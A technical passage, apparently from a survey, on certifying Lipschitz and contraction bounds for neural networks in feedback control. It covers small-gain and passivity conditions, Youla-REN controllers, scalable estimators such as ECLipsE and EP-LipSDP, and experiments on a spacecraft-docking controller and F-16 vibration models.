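With one neuron, D and N matter only through their product t, and the formula becomes W = 2√(1 − c)Zt − t² with −1 ≤ Z ≤ 1. W has a maximum of 1 − c, at Z = 1 and t = √(1 − c), and decreases without bound as t grows, so it can take any value up to 1 − c. This is the right range because, if the slope of σ lies in [0, 1], every W in it makes the difference between two states with the same input decay exponentially at a rate of at least c.

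The formula enforces only contraction, not a chosen Lipschitz bound or any other constraint specified by (Q, S, R). These networks are therefore closer to the package's contracting type than to its general type.

State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear state update, which a graphics processor can evaluate for many time steps in parallel. Barbara and colleagues cite two recent constructions, by Massai and Ferrari-Trecate and by Zakwan and colleagues, that guarantee stability and an ℓ2 gain bound for any choice of free parameters, but they say neither has been tested at scale. For a linear model, a gain bound is also a Lipschitz bound, because differences between runs follow the same equations as the runs. With nonlinear layers, a gain bound does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound (see the u·sin(u) example in the first section), so a user who needs one should check that the guarantee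 covers differences between two inputs.

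## How the matrices are chosen to meet a performance goal

The constructions in the previous section take Q, S and R as given. There are four ways to choose them. We can calculate them from a requirement, such as the stability of a feedback loop. We can train one network for each of several values of γ and pick the best compromise. We can also optimize γ during training, or treat the matrices as unknowns and solve for them together with a stability condition.

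### Deriving the constraint from a feedback loop

Suppose a network controls a plant, the control engineer's term for the system being controlled. The network reads the plant's output y₁ and returns y₂. With negative feedback, the plant's input is w − y₂, where w is an outside disturbance. The plant satisfies the incremental IQC defined by (Q₁, S₁, R₁), and we want a suitable (Q₂, S₂, R₂) for the network.

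Compare two runs of the loop with the same disturbance. The plant's input difference is −Δy₂ and the network's is Δy₁, so the two IQC terms at each time step are

plant: Δy₁ᵀQ₁Δy₁ − 2Δy₂ᵀS₁Δy₁ + Δy₂ᵀR₁Δy₂
network: Δy₂ᵀQ₂Δy₂ + 2Δy₁ᵀS₂Δy₂ + Δy₁ᵀR₂Δy₁.

Multiply the network's term by a positive number a and add the two. The total is a quadratic form in (Δy₁, Δy₂) with the matrix

N = [[Q₁ + aR₂, −S₁ᵀ + aS₂], [−S₁ + aS₂ᵀ, R₁ + aQ₂]].

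If N ≺ 0, the total at each step is at most −δ(|Δy₁|² + |Δy₂|²) for some δ > 0. But the two IQCs keep the running sum at or above −(d₁ + a·d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the slack terms for the initial states. The squared output differences therefore sum to at most (d₁ + a·d₂)/δ, however long the loop runs, so they go to zero. If the plant and the network are each contracting, their states converge as well. A difference in w adds only terms that are linear or quadratic in Δw, so the loop also has a finite Lipschitz bound from disturbance to output.

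Wang and Manchester prove a version of this result by adding the two storage functions. Their loop adds the network's output instead of subtracting it, so their S has the opposite sign, and they set a = 1. Setting a = 1 loses no generality if we can rescale the matrices first, but it can make the test fail if the matrices are already fixed. For example, suppose the Lipschitz bounds are 2 and 0.4, written with −I on the outputs and γ²I on the inputs. With a = 1, the lower right entry of N is 4 − 1 = 3 and the test fails, but it passes for any a between 4 and 6.25.

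### Small gain

If both constraints are Lipschitz bounds, γ₁ for the plant and γ₂ for the network, the matrix N is diagonal. Its entries are −1/γ₁ + aγ₂ and γ₁ − a/γ₂, and both are negative when

γ₁γ₂ < a < 1/(γ₁γ₂).

Such an a exists exactly when γ₁γ₂ < 1, which is the incremental form of the small-gain condition. If the plant has a Lipschitz bound of 2, the condition holds for any network with a Lipschitz bound below 0.5.

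The margin below 0.5 determines how well the loop rejects disturbances. If both runs start from the same states and γ₂ = 0.4, then

‖Δy₁‖_T ≤ 2‖Δw − Δy₂‖_T ≤ 2‖Δw‖_T + 0.8‖Δy₁‖_T,

so ‖Δy₁‖_T ≤ 10‖Δw‖_T. At γ₂ = 0.25 the factor is 4, and at 0.49 it is 100. In general it is γ₁/(1 − γ₁γ₂), so if we want it to be at most g, we need γ₂ ≤ 1/γ₁ − 1/g. For the same plant and g = 5, the network's bound should be 0.3.

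*Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) fixes the controller's γ in the same way. It builds on *L2RU* (2025), which gives state-space models a prescribed bound. These are ordinary gain bounds, so they guarantee that the loop's signals stay bounded, but not that two runs of the loop converge.

A constraint derived from a requirement may not guarantee that requirement if the description of the plant is inaccurate. Suppose the true plant is yₜ₊₁ = 3uₜ, and the network multiplies its input by −0.4. The network satisfies its bound of 0.4, but the output's magnitude grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step.

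### A recipe for the network's matrices

We can also read a constraint for the network directly off N. With a = 1, choose

Q₂ = −R₁ − εI, S₂ = S₁ᵀ, R₂ = −Q₁ − εI

for a small ε > 0. Then N = −εI, and the loop is stable.

The recipe is admissible only if a network can satisfy the result. The requirement Q₂ ⪯ 0 means that R₁ + εI must be positive semidefinite. If it is positive definite, the previous section's condition on the direct path D₂₂ becomes

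−Q₁ − εI + S₁ᵀ(R₁ + εI)⁻¹S₁ ≻ 0.

For a plant with a Lipschitz bound of 2, Q₁ = −I/2 and R₁ = 2I, and both conditions hold if ε < 0.5. The network's Lipschitz bound is then √((0.5 − ε)/(2 + ε)), which is 0.44 at ε = 0.1 and approaches 0.5 as ε goes to 0.

The recipe fails for an input-passive plant with ν > 0 because R₁ = −2νI makes Q₂ positive when ε is small. Setting R₁ = 0 fixes this and still describes the plant correctly, though less precisely.

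### Passive plants

A Lipschitz bound ignores the sign of the plant's response. Take a memoryless plant with one input and one output, whose slopes lie between 0 and 2. It has a Lipschitz bound of 2, so small gain limits the network's slopes to between −0.5 and 0.5. But the plant is also strictly output passive with ρ = ½, which means Q₁ = −1, S₁ = 1 and R₁ = 0. With ε = 0.1, the recipe requires the network's slope k to satisfy

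−0.1k² + 2k + 0.9 ≥ 0,

which allows every slope from −0.44 to 20.4. A smaller ε raises the upper limit further.

To check this, suppose the plant has slope s. Then Δy₁ = s(Δw − kΔy₁), so Δy₁ = sΔw/(1 + sk). With s = 2, a network slope of −0.4 produces the worst-case factor of 10, while a slope of +0.4 gives 1.11 and a slope of 20 gives 0.05. Only negative slopes are dangerous here, but the small-gain condition also excludes large positive ones.

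If all we know about the plant is that it is passive, it may have no finite Lipschitz bound, and small gain then allows no network at all apart from a constant one. A network that is strictly passive in both senses, with ν > 0 and ρ > 0, still works, because N is then diagonal with entries −2ν and −2ρ. For runs from the same states, the plant's passivity gives ΣΔy₁ᵀ(Δw − Δy₂) ≥ 0, and the network's gives ΣΔy₁ᵀΔy₂ ≥ ν‖Δy₁‖²_T. Together they give

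ν‖Δy₁‖²_T ≤ ΣΔy₁ᵀΔw ≤ ‖Δy₁‖_T‖Δw‖_T,

so the factor from disturbance to output is at most 1/ν. With ν = 0.1 it is 10, and with ν = 1 it is 1. A stronger response from the network makes this guarantee better, whereas under small gain it makes the guarantee worse.

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *LipKernel* that if a network has a Lipschitz bound below μ, adding μu to its output makes the sum incrementally passive. With μ = 1 and a bound of 0.9, the slopes of the sum lie between 0.1 and 1.9, so it is strictly passive in both senses.

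Passivity is harder to use in sampled systems because a passive discrete-time system must respond to its current input, and many sampled plants respond only one step later. A small-gain argument may still apply to those plants.

### Youla-REN: acting on prediction errors

When the plant responds strongly to its input, the small-gain condition permits few useful networks. Wang and Manchester's Youla-REN avoids this problem by changing the network's input. A fixed linear controller already stabilizes an uncertain linear plant, and the network adds a correction v to the controller's output. A model of the plant receives the same v and predicts the plant's state. The network, a REN, receives only the difference between the measured state and the prediction.

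If the model is exact, v affects the plant and the prediction equally, so it cancels in the difference. The network's output then never feeds back into its input, and any contracting network with a finite Lipschitz bound γ keeps the system stable. If the model is inexact, some of the effect of v remains in the difference, which creates a feedback loop. Let α be the Lipschitz bound from v to the prediction error. The loop is stable if γ < 1/α, so the uncertainty about the plant determines how tight the network's constraint must be.

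A one-state example shows how much this helps. Suppose the stabilized plant follows xₜ₊₁ = pxₜ + vₜ, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model uses p = 0.5. The worst case for both calculations is a constant v of 1 with p = 0.6, which drives the plant to 2.5 and the prediction to 2. So α = 0.5, and the network's bound must be below 2. If the network read the state directly, the gain would be 2.5 and the bound would have to be below 0.4. Knowing p to within 0.05 instead of 0.1 would lower α to 0.22 and raise the limit from 2 to 4.5.

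Wang and Manchester tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole whose mass lies between 0.2 and 2 kg. They estimated that the network's bound could be 60 if its input was prediction errors, but only about 6 if its input was the state. They also designed the fixed controller to make the gain from v to the state small, which leaves the network more freedom. After 250 epochs, the Youla-REN's cost was 0.55% above that of the optimal controller given the mass. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, was 7.72% above the optimum when used in the same place in the controller without a Lipschitz constraint. This rose to 16.14% when they shifted the range of starting positions so that only half of it overlapped the training range.

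*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements. An observer, a model that corrects its state estimate from the measurements, now supplies the prediction. The paper proves that with an exact model, any contracting and Lipschitz network keeps the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz if the plant is linear or the network can read the plant's full state. This is not guaranteed when the plant is nonlinear, only partly measured and subject to unknown disturbances.

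Their counterexample has one state. With the reference signal at zero, the plant is xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| + uₜ + wₜ, and the observer is a copy of it without w. The network is u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), where e is the prediction error, so its Lipschitz bound is 5. Suppose w equals 2 at every step. If the plant starts at 0 and the observer at −1, the plant's state settles at about −1.44. If the plant starts at −1 and the observer at 0, the plant's state cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. This happens because the absolute value stops the effect of u from cancelling in e when the plant and observer are in different states.

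Barbara and colleagues prove that the state still stays within a distance proportional to the size of the disturbance. To recover contraction, we have to bound the network more tightly. The plant and the observer each have a Lipschitz bound of 2 from u, so the bound from u to e is at most 4, and a Lipschitz bound below 0.25 on the network is enough.

They also tested a cart-pole with an uncertain mass and placed a filter in front of the network, as in the frequency-weighted constraints of the second section. The network's bound was 1.7 with the filter and 120 without it. The filtered version performed better despite its lower bound, because the filter makes the permitted gain depend on frequency. By their formula for the filter, the network and filter together could have a gain of about 0.04 for slow signals and up to 3,400 for very fast ones, while the unfiltered network was limited to 120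 at every frequency. When the network received the measurements directly, through a filter of the same shape, the permitted gain was about 227 times smaller at every frequency, and performance dropped sharply. All these controllers had a stability guarantee, so the difference in performance came from how tightly the guarantee constrained them.

### Protecting some directions more than others

A single γ gives the same bound for all input errors of the same size. LipKernel, a method for building Lipschitz-bounded convolutional networks, instead uses the weighted bound from the second section, ΔyᵀW_outΔy ≤ ΔuᵀW_inΔu. Pauli and colleagues suggest choosing W_in based on the expected perturbations and W_out based on how much each output matters.

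Suppose a network reads two sensors. The first can be wrong by 0.5 and the second by 0.01, so we expect errors in the ellipse (Δu₁/0.5)² + (Δu₂/0.01)² ≤ 1. We want no such error to change the output by more than 0.1. Setting W_out = I and W_in = diag(0.04, 100) achieves this, because

|Δy|² ≤ 0.04Δu₁² + 100Δu₂² ≤ 0.01

everywhere in the ellipse. The network can respond to the first sensor with a gain of 0.2 and to the second with a gain of 10. An unweighted Lipschitz bound that gives the same guarantee must be 0.2 for both sensors, so the accurate sensor would lose most of its influence.

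The weights can be poorly chosen if the error model is wrong. For example, if a fault makes the second sensor drift by 0.5, the weighted constraint allows the output to change by 5, whereas the unweighted bound would limit the change to 0.1.

### Sweeping γ

When no requirement determines γ, we can train a network at each of several values and choose the one that does best on whatever we measure on held-out data, usually accuracy and sensitivity to perturbations. Revay and colleagues compare F-16 vibration models trained with bounds from 10 to 100, and a later section gives the trade-off curve.

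The resulting γ is a compromise for that dataset, network size and training budget, and it may be far above what a feedback loop can tolerate. If the network will be used in a loop, we should first calculate the largest γ the loop can tolerate and sweep only below it. Using the same test data to choose γ and to report the final accuracy can also make that accuracy look too high.

Sweeps are practical for one or two numbers but not for whole matrices. With two inputs and two outputs, Q, S and R contain ten independent numbers, or nine after we remove the overall scale. Trying three values for each of the nine would take 19,683 training runs.

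### Learning γ during training

If γ is trainable, as it can be in RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, ordinary training does little to keep it small. Every network that satisfies a bound of 5 also satisfies a bound of 10, so raising γ cannot increase the lowest achievable training loss.

Label noise can increase γ. If two training inputs are 0.01 apart and noise makes their labels differ by 0.1, fitting both exactly requires a slope of 10, even if the true function is flat.

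In classification, γ can grow without any change in the network's decisions. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score margin of the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises a margin of 1 to 10, cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005, and multiplies γ by 10. The certified radius from the first section, m/(√2γ), stays the same, and so does the network's robustness. A small γ therefore does not by itself make a classifier robust, because robustness depends on the margin relative to γ.

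Adding a penalty λγ to the loss stops the growth, but then we have to choose λ. If every example's margin equals γ, the penalised loss is log(1 + e^(−γ)) + λγ, which is smallest at γ = 4.6 for λ = 0.01 and at γ = 6.9 for λ = 0.001. Choosing λ may therefore require a separate sweep.

Training can learn matrices used only in the proof without weakening the guarantee. LipKernel learns a matrix Xₖ between each pair of layers, in the same kind of chain that the third section described. These matrices cancel when we add the layers' inequalities, so only W_in and W_out remain in the final guarantee. The user fixes both before training.

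### Solving for the matrices

Revay and colleagues mention that Q, S and R can also be decision variables in a separate optimisation problem that checks the stability of an interconnected system. This works because, for a fixed a, N depends affinely on both sets of matrices. For a known linear plant, the plant's IQC is an LMI in its storage matrix and (Q₁, S₁, R₁). A semidefinite program can therefore search for the plant's description and the network's constraint together. We then fix the network's Q, S and R and train as usual.

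The stability condition has many solutions, so the program also needs an objective. For a plant with a Lipschitz bound of 2, network bounds of 0.001 and 0.4 both pass the test, but a bound of 0.001 means the network's output can barely change with its input. Maximising the network's Lipschitz bound is better, but it can still miss less restrictive constraints. For the passive plant with slopes between 0 and 2, it gives a limit of 0.5, because a pure Lipschitz constraint fixes S₂ = 0. A program that also chooses S₂ can find the constraint that allows slopes up to 20.4.

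Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, learn the matrices with neural networks. Their constraint describes the plant, not the controller, and it concerns a single run instead of the difference between two. They look for a storage function V and matrices Q(x), S(x) and R(x), which may vary with the state x, such that

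dV/dt ≤ xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu

for every state and control input in a chosen region. If R is positive definite, the control u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx makes the right side as small as possible. The minimum is −xᵀ(SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q)x, so if SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q is also positive definite, V decreases and the plant settles at zero. The controller therefore comes directly from the learned matrices.

The unstable plant dx/dt = x + u is simple enough to solve by hand. With V = x², Q = 6, S = 3 and R = 1, the right side minus the left is

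6x² + 6xu + u² − (2x² + 2xu) = (2x + u)²,

which is never negative. Since SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q = 3, the control u = −3x stabilizes the plant, and the closed loop is dx/dt = −2x.

For harder plants, Wang and colleagues train the four functions on sampled points, then use a solver that either proves the inequalities over the whole region or returns a point where one of them fails. Training continues with the failed points until the proof succeeds. They also prove that the controller is optimal for a cost function that depends on the learned functions. Training pushes this cost function towards the one the user specified but doesn't guarantee that they match, so a provably stable controller may not be optimal for the user's goal.

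## Computed certificates and how tight they are

Once a network is trained, we have to compute a bound from its weights. Exact values are available only for small networks, so most studies compare one upper bound with another. A common reference is the product bound from the third section, which requires almost no computation.

### Local and global bounds

In an early study, Hashemi and colleagues measured how much tighter a Lipschitz bound becomes when it only has to hold on a region of inputs. They generated random tanh networks of several sizes, restricted every input entry to lie between −ε and ε, and divided the local bound by the global one. The ratio, averaged over ten networks of each size, approached 1 as ε grew, because the slope intervals widen toward the global interval [0, 1] on larger regions.

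They then certified an MNIST digit classifier with 200 ReLUs in three hidden layers. For the one image they tested, the scores could move by 11.14 in ℓ2 norm without changing the label. A change of ε in all 784 pixels has ℓ2 norm 28ε, so the label cannot change if 28εL is below 11.14, where L is the Lipschitz bound. The global bound was 14.38, which gives ε = 0.0277. The local bound grows with ε, so they searched for the ε at which 28εL equals 11.14 and found 0.0589, with a local bound of 6.75. They had trained the network to resist changes of 0.05 per pixel, and only the local bound certifies that much. The gain could be larger or smaller for other images.

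The same paper certified a control loop in which a network with 64 ReLUs steers a plant with two state variables. The proof that the state cannot leave a region worked only for a region where both variables stay below 0.669 in absolute value, although the controller was designed for values up to 5. Part of this gap is due to the plant itself, because the control input is limited to ±1 and, by the plant's equations, no such input can stop the second variable from growing once it exceeds 2.5.

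### Why the cost grows

In LipSDP, each neuron adds a row to the matrix and an unknown multiplier. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), solving an LMI with A rows and B unknowns takes time proportional to A³ + A²B². With n hidden layers of m neurons, both A and B are about nm, so the time grows like n⁴m⁴, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 16.

Memory often runs out first. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried a standard solver on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The matrix has 4,021 rows, and the solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB.

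One early remedy, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, was to cut the network into short pieces, bound each piece and multiply the results, which loses accuracy at every cut. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used the zeros in the matrix to split the LMI into smaller ones without losing accuracy. It also had a parameter, τ, for tightening the bound further, but Xu and Sivaranjani point out that only τ = 0 gives valid bounds, because the other values rely on the coupled multipliers that the third section showed to be wrong.

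### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

ECLipsE uses the chain of matrices Xₖ from the third section, divided by L² so that it starts with X₀ = I. Once we know Xₖ₋₁ and the multipliers Λₖ, the largest matrix that the layer's condition allows is

Xₖ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖXₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

After the last hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound is the smallest L for which L²X ⪰ WᵀW, where W contains the output weights. Only Λₖ is left to choose. ECLipsE chooses it using the next layer's weights, by maximizing c subject to Xₖ ⪰ cWₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁, which is a semidefinite program the size of one layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, doesn't use the next layer's weights and instead uses a formula for a single multiplier shared by the whole layer.

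The third section's example, f(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of 2. ECLipsE computes a bound of 1. ECLipsE-Fast sets both multipliers to ½, which gives X₁ = [[¾, −¼], [−¼, ¾]] and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41. It can't give a tighter bound because it sets the multipliers without using the output weights.

The time now grows as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Xu and Sivaranjani tested both on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound, along with its computing time.

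| Layers | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 50 | – | 0.670 (82 s) | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | – | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

ECLipsE's bounds stayed within about 1% of LipSDP's wherever both finished, although choosing the multipliers one layer at a time could in principle give a much worse bound than choosing them together. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 neurons, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer.

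The same experiments do not show how far these bounds are from the true constants. Another method, CPLip, reported smaller bounds, but on every network it finished, its figure is almost exactly half the bound from LipSDP with one multiplier per layer. A constant factor of 2 across so many random networks is more likely a scaling mistake than a tighter bound.

### EP-LipSDP: first-order optimisation

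Wang, Hu and colleagues keep the large LMI but replace the solver. The LMI requires that a matrix C, which depends affinely on the unknowns, have no positive eigenvalue. Their reformulation, EP-LipSDP, turns this requirement into a penalty and minimises

ζ + k·max(0, λ_max(C)),

where ζ is twice the Lipschitz bound, λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and k is a fixed number. If k is too small, the minimum can violate the LMI and give a false bound. To find a safe k, they use the fact that an activation function with slopes in [0, 1] never amplifies a change. The layers' weights therefore limit how far each neuron can move when the input moves by 1. Adding these limits to the problem doesn't change its answer, but it yields a value of k, computed from the weights, for which the minimum equals the LipSDP bound exactly.

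The unknowns now only have to be non-negative, so ordinary gradient methods work. Every value the optimiser reaches is at or above the minimum, so it is already a valid bound and we can stop at any time. However, to save time, the software, LipDiff, estimates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which can underestimate it. The final bound therefore needs an exact eigenvalue, and LipDiff keeps the full matrix to compute one.

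The table shows the bounds for one output score of each network.

| Network | Rows in the matrix | Product bound | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff, random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one layer of 128 ReLUs | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 5.89 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 2,202 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 1,732 |

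LipDiff normally starts from a point, given by a formula, that reproduces the product bound. The last column shows how much this starting point matters. A run that starts there and keeps its best value can't end above the product bound, so the starting point may also explain why Xu and Sivaranjani got such poor results from LipDiff, including a bound 2.6 million times the product bound on a 50-layer network.

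Even from the good start, LipDiff doesn't always reach the minimum. On the MNIST convolutional network, a slower version with exact eigenvalues reached a bound of 13.08, so 14.76 was at least 13% above the best bound the LMI allows. For AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, Wang and colleagues had to cut the network into pieces again. Their bound was 73% below the product bound, but there is no LipSDP value to compare it with.

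*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP-based methods as still much less scalable than the product bound. It introduces better multiplier formulas for ECLipsE-Fast, such as ECLipsE-SN and ECLipsE-GC.

### A network in a loop with an uncertain component

In September 2026, Zichen Wang, Peter Seiler, Geir Dullerud and Bin Hu used these estimators to certify whole feedback loops, in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. In each loop, a linear plant exchanges signals with a network, whose output is w, and with an uncertain component, whose output is q. The uncertain component might be a saturating actuator, a delay or dynamics missing from the plant model. A disturbance d enters the loop, and e is the output we care about. They seek a Lipschitz bound from d to e, here called the gain of the loop, that holds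 for every uncertain component satisfying the given incremental constraints.

The full proof adds the neurons' inequalities and the uncertain component's constraints to the growth of a storage function. This gives one LMI with a row for every neuron, so it has the same scaling problem as LipSDP.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues split it in two. Let ξ contain the states of the plant and of any filters, together with q and d. The plant's part of the LMI involves only Δξ and Δw, and none of the neurons in the earlier layers. We can therefore look for matrices Q, S and R that meet two conditions:

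- The neuron inequalities prove that ΔwᵀQΔw + 2ΔξᵀSΔw + ΔξᵀRΔξ ≥ 0.
- The loop meets its target gain whenever that inequality holds.

In the study, the coupling variables Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the negatives of R, Q and S. Together they define an incremental quadratic constraint on the network, chosen to suit this plant. Splitting the LMI loses nothing, because if the full LMI holds, we can build suitable matrices from the plant's part of it plus a small multiple of the identity. The small-gain test from the previous section is the special case in which S = 0 and Q and R are multiples of the identity.

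The network's half still has a row for every neuron. To shrink it, they take the multipliers for all layers except the last from a Lipschitz estimator such as ECLipsE or EP-LipSDP. With those multipliers fixed, they can eliminate the layers one at a time, much as ECLipsE does. The remaining LMI depends on the plant and on the widths of the last two layers. With 50 neurons per layer, it covers 100 neurons at any depth, whereas the full LMI covers 1,000 neurons at 20 layers and 250,000 at 5,000 layers.

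### Refining the coupling matrices

The drawback is that the estimator's multipliers were chosen to give a small Lipschitz bound, without taking the plant into account. The study therefore improves the matrices in rounds. For a trial value of the gain, each round has three steps.

1. Measure the network's inputs in the norm that R defines, and run the Lipschitz estimator to get multipliers for every layer except the last.
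2. Keep R and those multipliers fixed, and solve for Q, S, the last layer's multipliers and the storage matrix.
3. Keep Q, S and all the multipliers fixed, and solve for R and the storage matrix.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise the amount by which the plant's condition fails. If this amount becomes negative, the trial gain is certified, and we can try a smaller one. Otherwise the next round starts from the new R. Step 3 never increases this amount, but a new round can, because the estimator in step 1 minimises a different quantity.

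After ten rounds without success, the algorithm returns "unknown", but the loop may still have that gain. The same is true if the full LMI fails. For example, the third section's g(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, so the loop xₜ₊₁ = 0.6g(xₜ) is stable, with the state shrinking to 0.6 of its size at every step. But the neuron inequalities allow g to have a slope of 2, so a proof based on them would also have to cover xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ. That loop diverges, so no certificate of this kind exists.

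### How much accuracy the split gives up

The study tests two made-up plants, one with a single state and one with five. The table shows the certified gains for networks with 50 neurons per layer. The refined and small-gain columns use EP-LipSDP, except at 5,000 layers, where it also runs out of memory and ECLipsE-GC replaces it.

| Layers | One state: full LMI | Refined | Small gain | Five states: full LMI | Refined | Small gain |
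| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 40 | 6.47 | 6.52 | 7.44 | 7.80 | 8.01 | 10.26 |
| 60 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 80 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.28 | out of memory | 7.73 | 9.35 |
| 100 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5,000 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

At 20 layers, the refined bound is 0.5% above the full LMI bound for the first plant and 2% above it for the second, while the small-gain bound is 14% and 27% above it. A version of the full LMI that exploits its zeros gave the same bounds and ran out of memory at the same depth on a laptop with 16 GB.

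The choice of Lipschitz estimator can matter more than the refinement. For the one-state plant at 100 layers, the refined method with ECLipsE-SN certifies a bound of 10.32, which is worse than the 7.35 from plain small gain with EP-LipSDP. A poor Lipschitz estimate and a poor description of the coupling both loosen the bound, and the refinement mainly improves the description.

All these numbers are upper bounds. The study gives no lower bound, such as the largest gain found by searching for harmful disturbances, so we don't know how far 6.48 is above the loop's true gain. At 5,000 layers the full LMI's value is also missing, so we can only say that 6.92 is a tighter bound than 7.61. The refined method took about as long as small gain, but the published times cover only a single check at the final gain, not the search for it.

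### Spacecraft docking

The third test is closer to a real problem: a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another one in a plane. Its state consists of two relative positions and two relative velocities. A standard linear controller computes the thrust, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. Each thruster may produce up to 5% more or less thrust than commanded. The gain is taken from a disturbance in the thrust to the state.

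The full LMI certifies a gain of 1.15. The refined method certifies 1.23 and small gain 1.79, both again using EP-LipSDP. The small-gain bound is 56% above the full LMI bound, a larger gap than in either synthetic example. With a gain of 1.15, a long-lasting thrust disturbance of 0.1 newtons (root mean square) changes the state by at most about 0.115, in a norm that combines metres and metres per second.

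This example shows that the coupling matters for a physical plant, but it doesn't test the method's main advantage, because the network is small enough for the full LMI. The dynamics are linear and the model puts no limit on thrust. The researchers built the controller for the study, starting from a published benchmark, so the result doesn't certify a controller already in use.

### Trajectories that converge without settling

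The LMI guarantees that any two runs of the loop approach each other if there is no disturbance. It is tempting to conclude that the state settles at a fixed point. Wang, Seiler and colleagues prove that it need not, using a loop with one state:

xₜ₊₁ = (0.5 + βₜ)xₜ + b.

The constant b is the output of a one-neuron network that ignores its input. The uncertain component contributes βₜxₜ, where βₜ is 0.2 at even times and 0.1 at odd times. The difference between two runs is multiplied alternately by 0.7 and 0.6, so it shrinks quickly to zero, and the LMI has a solution. But a fixed point x* must satisfy both x* = 0.7x* + b and x* = 0.6x* + b, which is impossible unless b = 0. With b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

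The example works because the uncertain component changes with time. If β were constant, the state would settle at b/(0.5 − β). The incremental constraint allows the component to change over time, so the certificate has to cover that case.

The problem disappears under the extra assumption that at least one run converges to a point. Every other run approaches that run, so they all converge to the same point. If the biases and the disturbance are zero, the assumption holds automatically, since the state can stay at zero forever. With biases, it must be established separately.

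The study also proves a weaker guarantee that doesn't require a convergent run. Every run stays bounded if the uncertain component satisfies its constraints in the form that weights later terms more heavily (ρ < 1). The synthetic examples assume only the unweighted form, ρ = 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them as stated. It covers the docking example because the 5% limit holds at every step and therefore under any weighting. The certificate shows that the spacecraft's state stays bounded when there is no disturbance. It doesn't show that the spacecraft comes to rest at the docking point, because the network has biases and the 5% limit allows thruster errors that vary with time.

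## Training experiments: accuracy against certified robustness

Researchers train constrained and unconstrained networks on the same task and compare their errors on new data to measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy, which a certificate for a finished network doesn't show. They also attack both kinds of network, because a loss of accuracy isn't worthwhile if the unconstrained network is already robust.

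### Vibrations of an F-16

Revay and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind when they introduced RENs in 2021. Their data come from an F-16 fighter with a shaker mounted on its wing and three accelerometers recording the vibrations. The models predict the accelerations from the shaker's signal. The dataset has seven recordings at varying amplitudes, each with 73,728 samples. They used four for training and three for testing. The error is the ℓ2 norm of the difference between prediction and measurement, divided by the norm of the measurement, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 100%.

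Some RENs were trained with certified Lipschitz bounds from 10 to 100, and others with contraction as the only constraint. After training, gradient ascent was used to look for two input sequences and an initial state that maximize ‖Δy‖_T/‖Δu‖_T. The search can miss the worst pair, so the largest ratio it finds is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, while the certificate gives an upper bound. For example, the true constant of the acyclic REN with a certified bound of 10 lies between 8.8 and 10.

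| Certified bound | Acyclic REN: observed sensitivity | Error | REN with full D₁₁: observed sensitivity | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.56 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| contraction only | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.26 | 16.8% |

For bounds up to 40, the certified value is at most 17% above the true constant. At 100, the gap between the certified and observed values is much wider. Either the search missed a worse pair of inputs, or the trained network is less sensitive than the bound allows. In the second case, solving the third section's LMI for the trained weights might prove a bound below 100. The networks with contraction alone have no stated upper bound, so their true constants could be far above the observed values.

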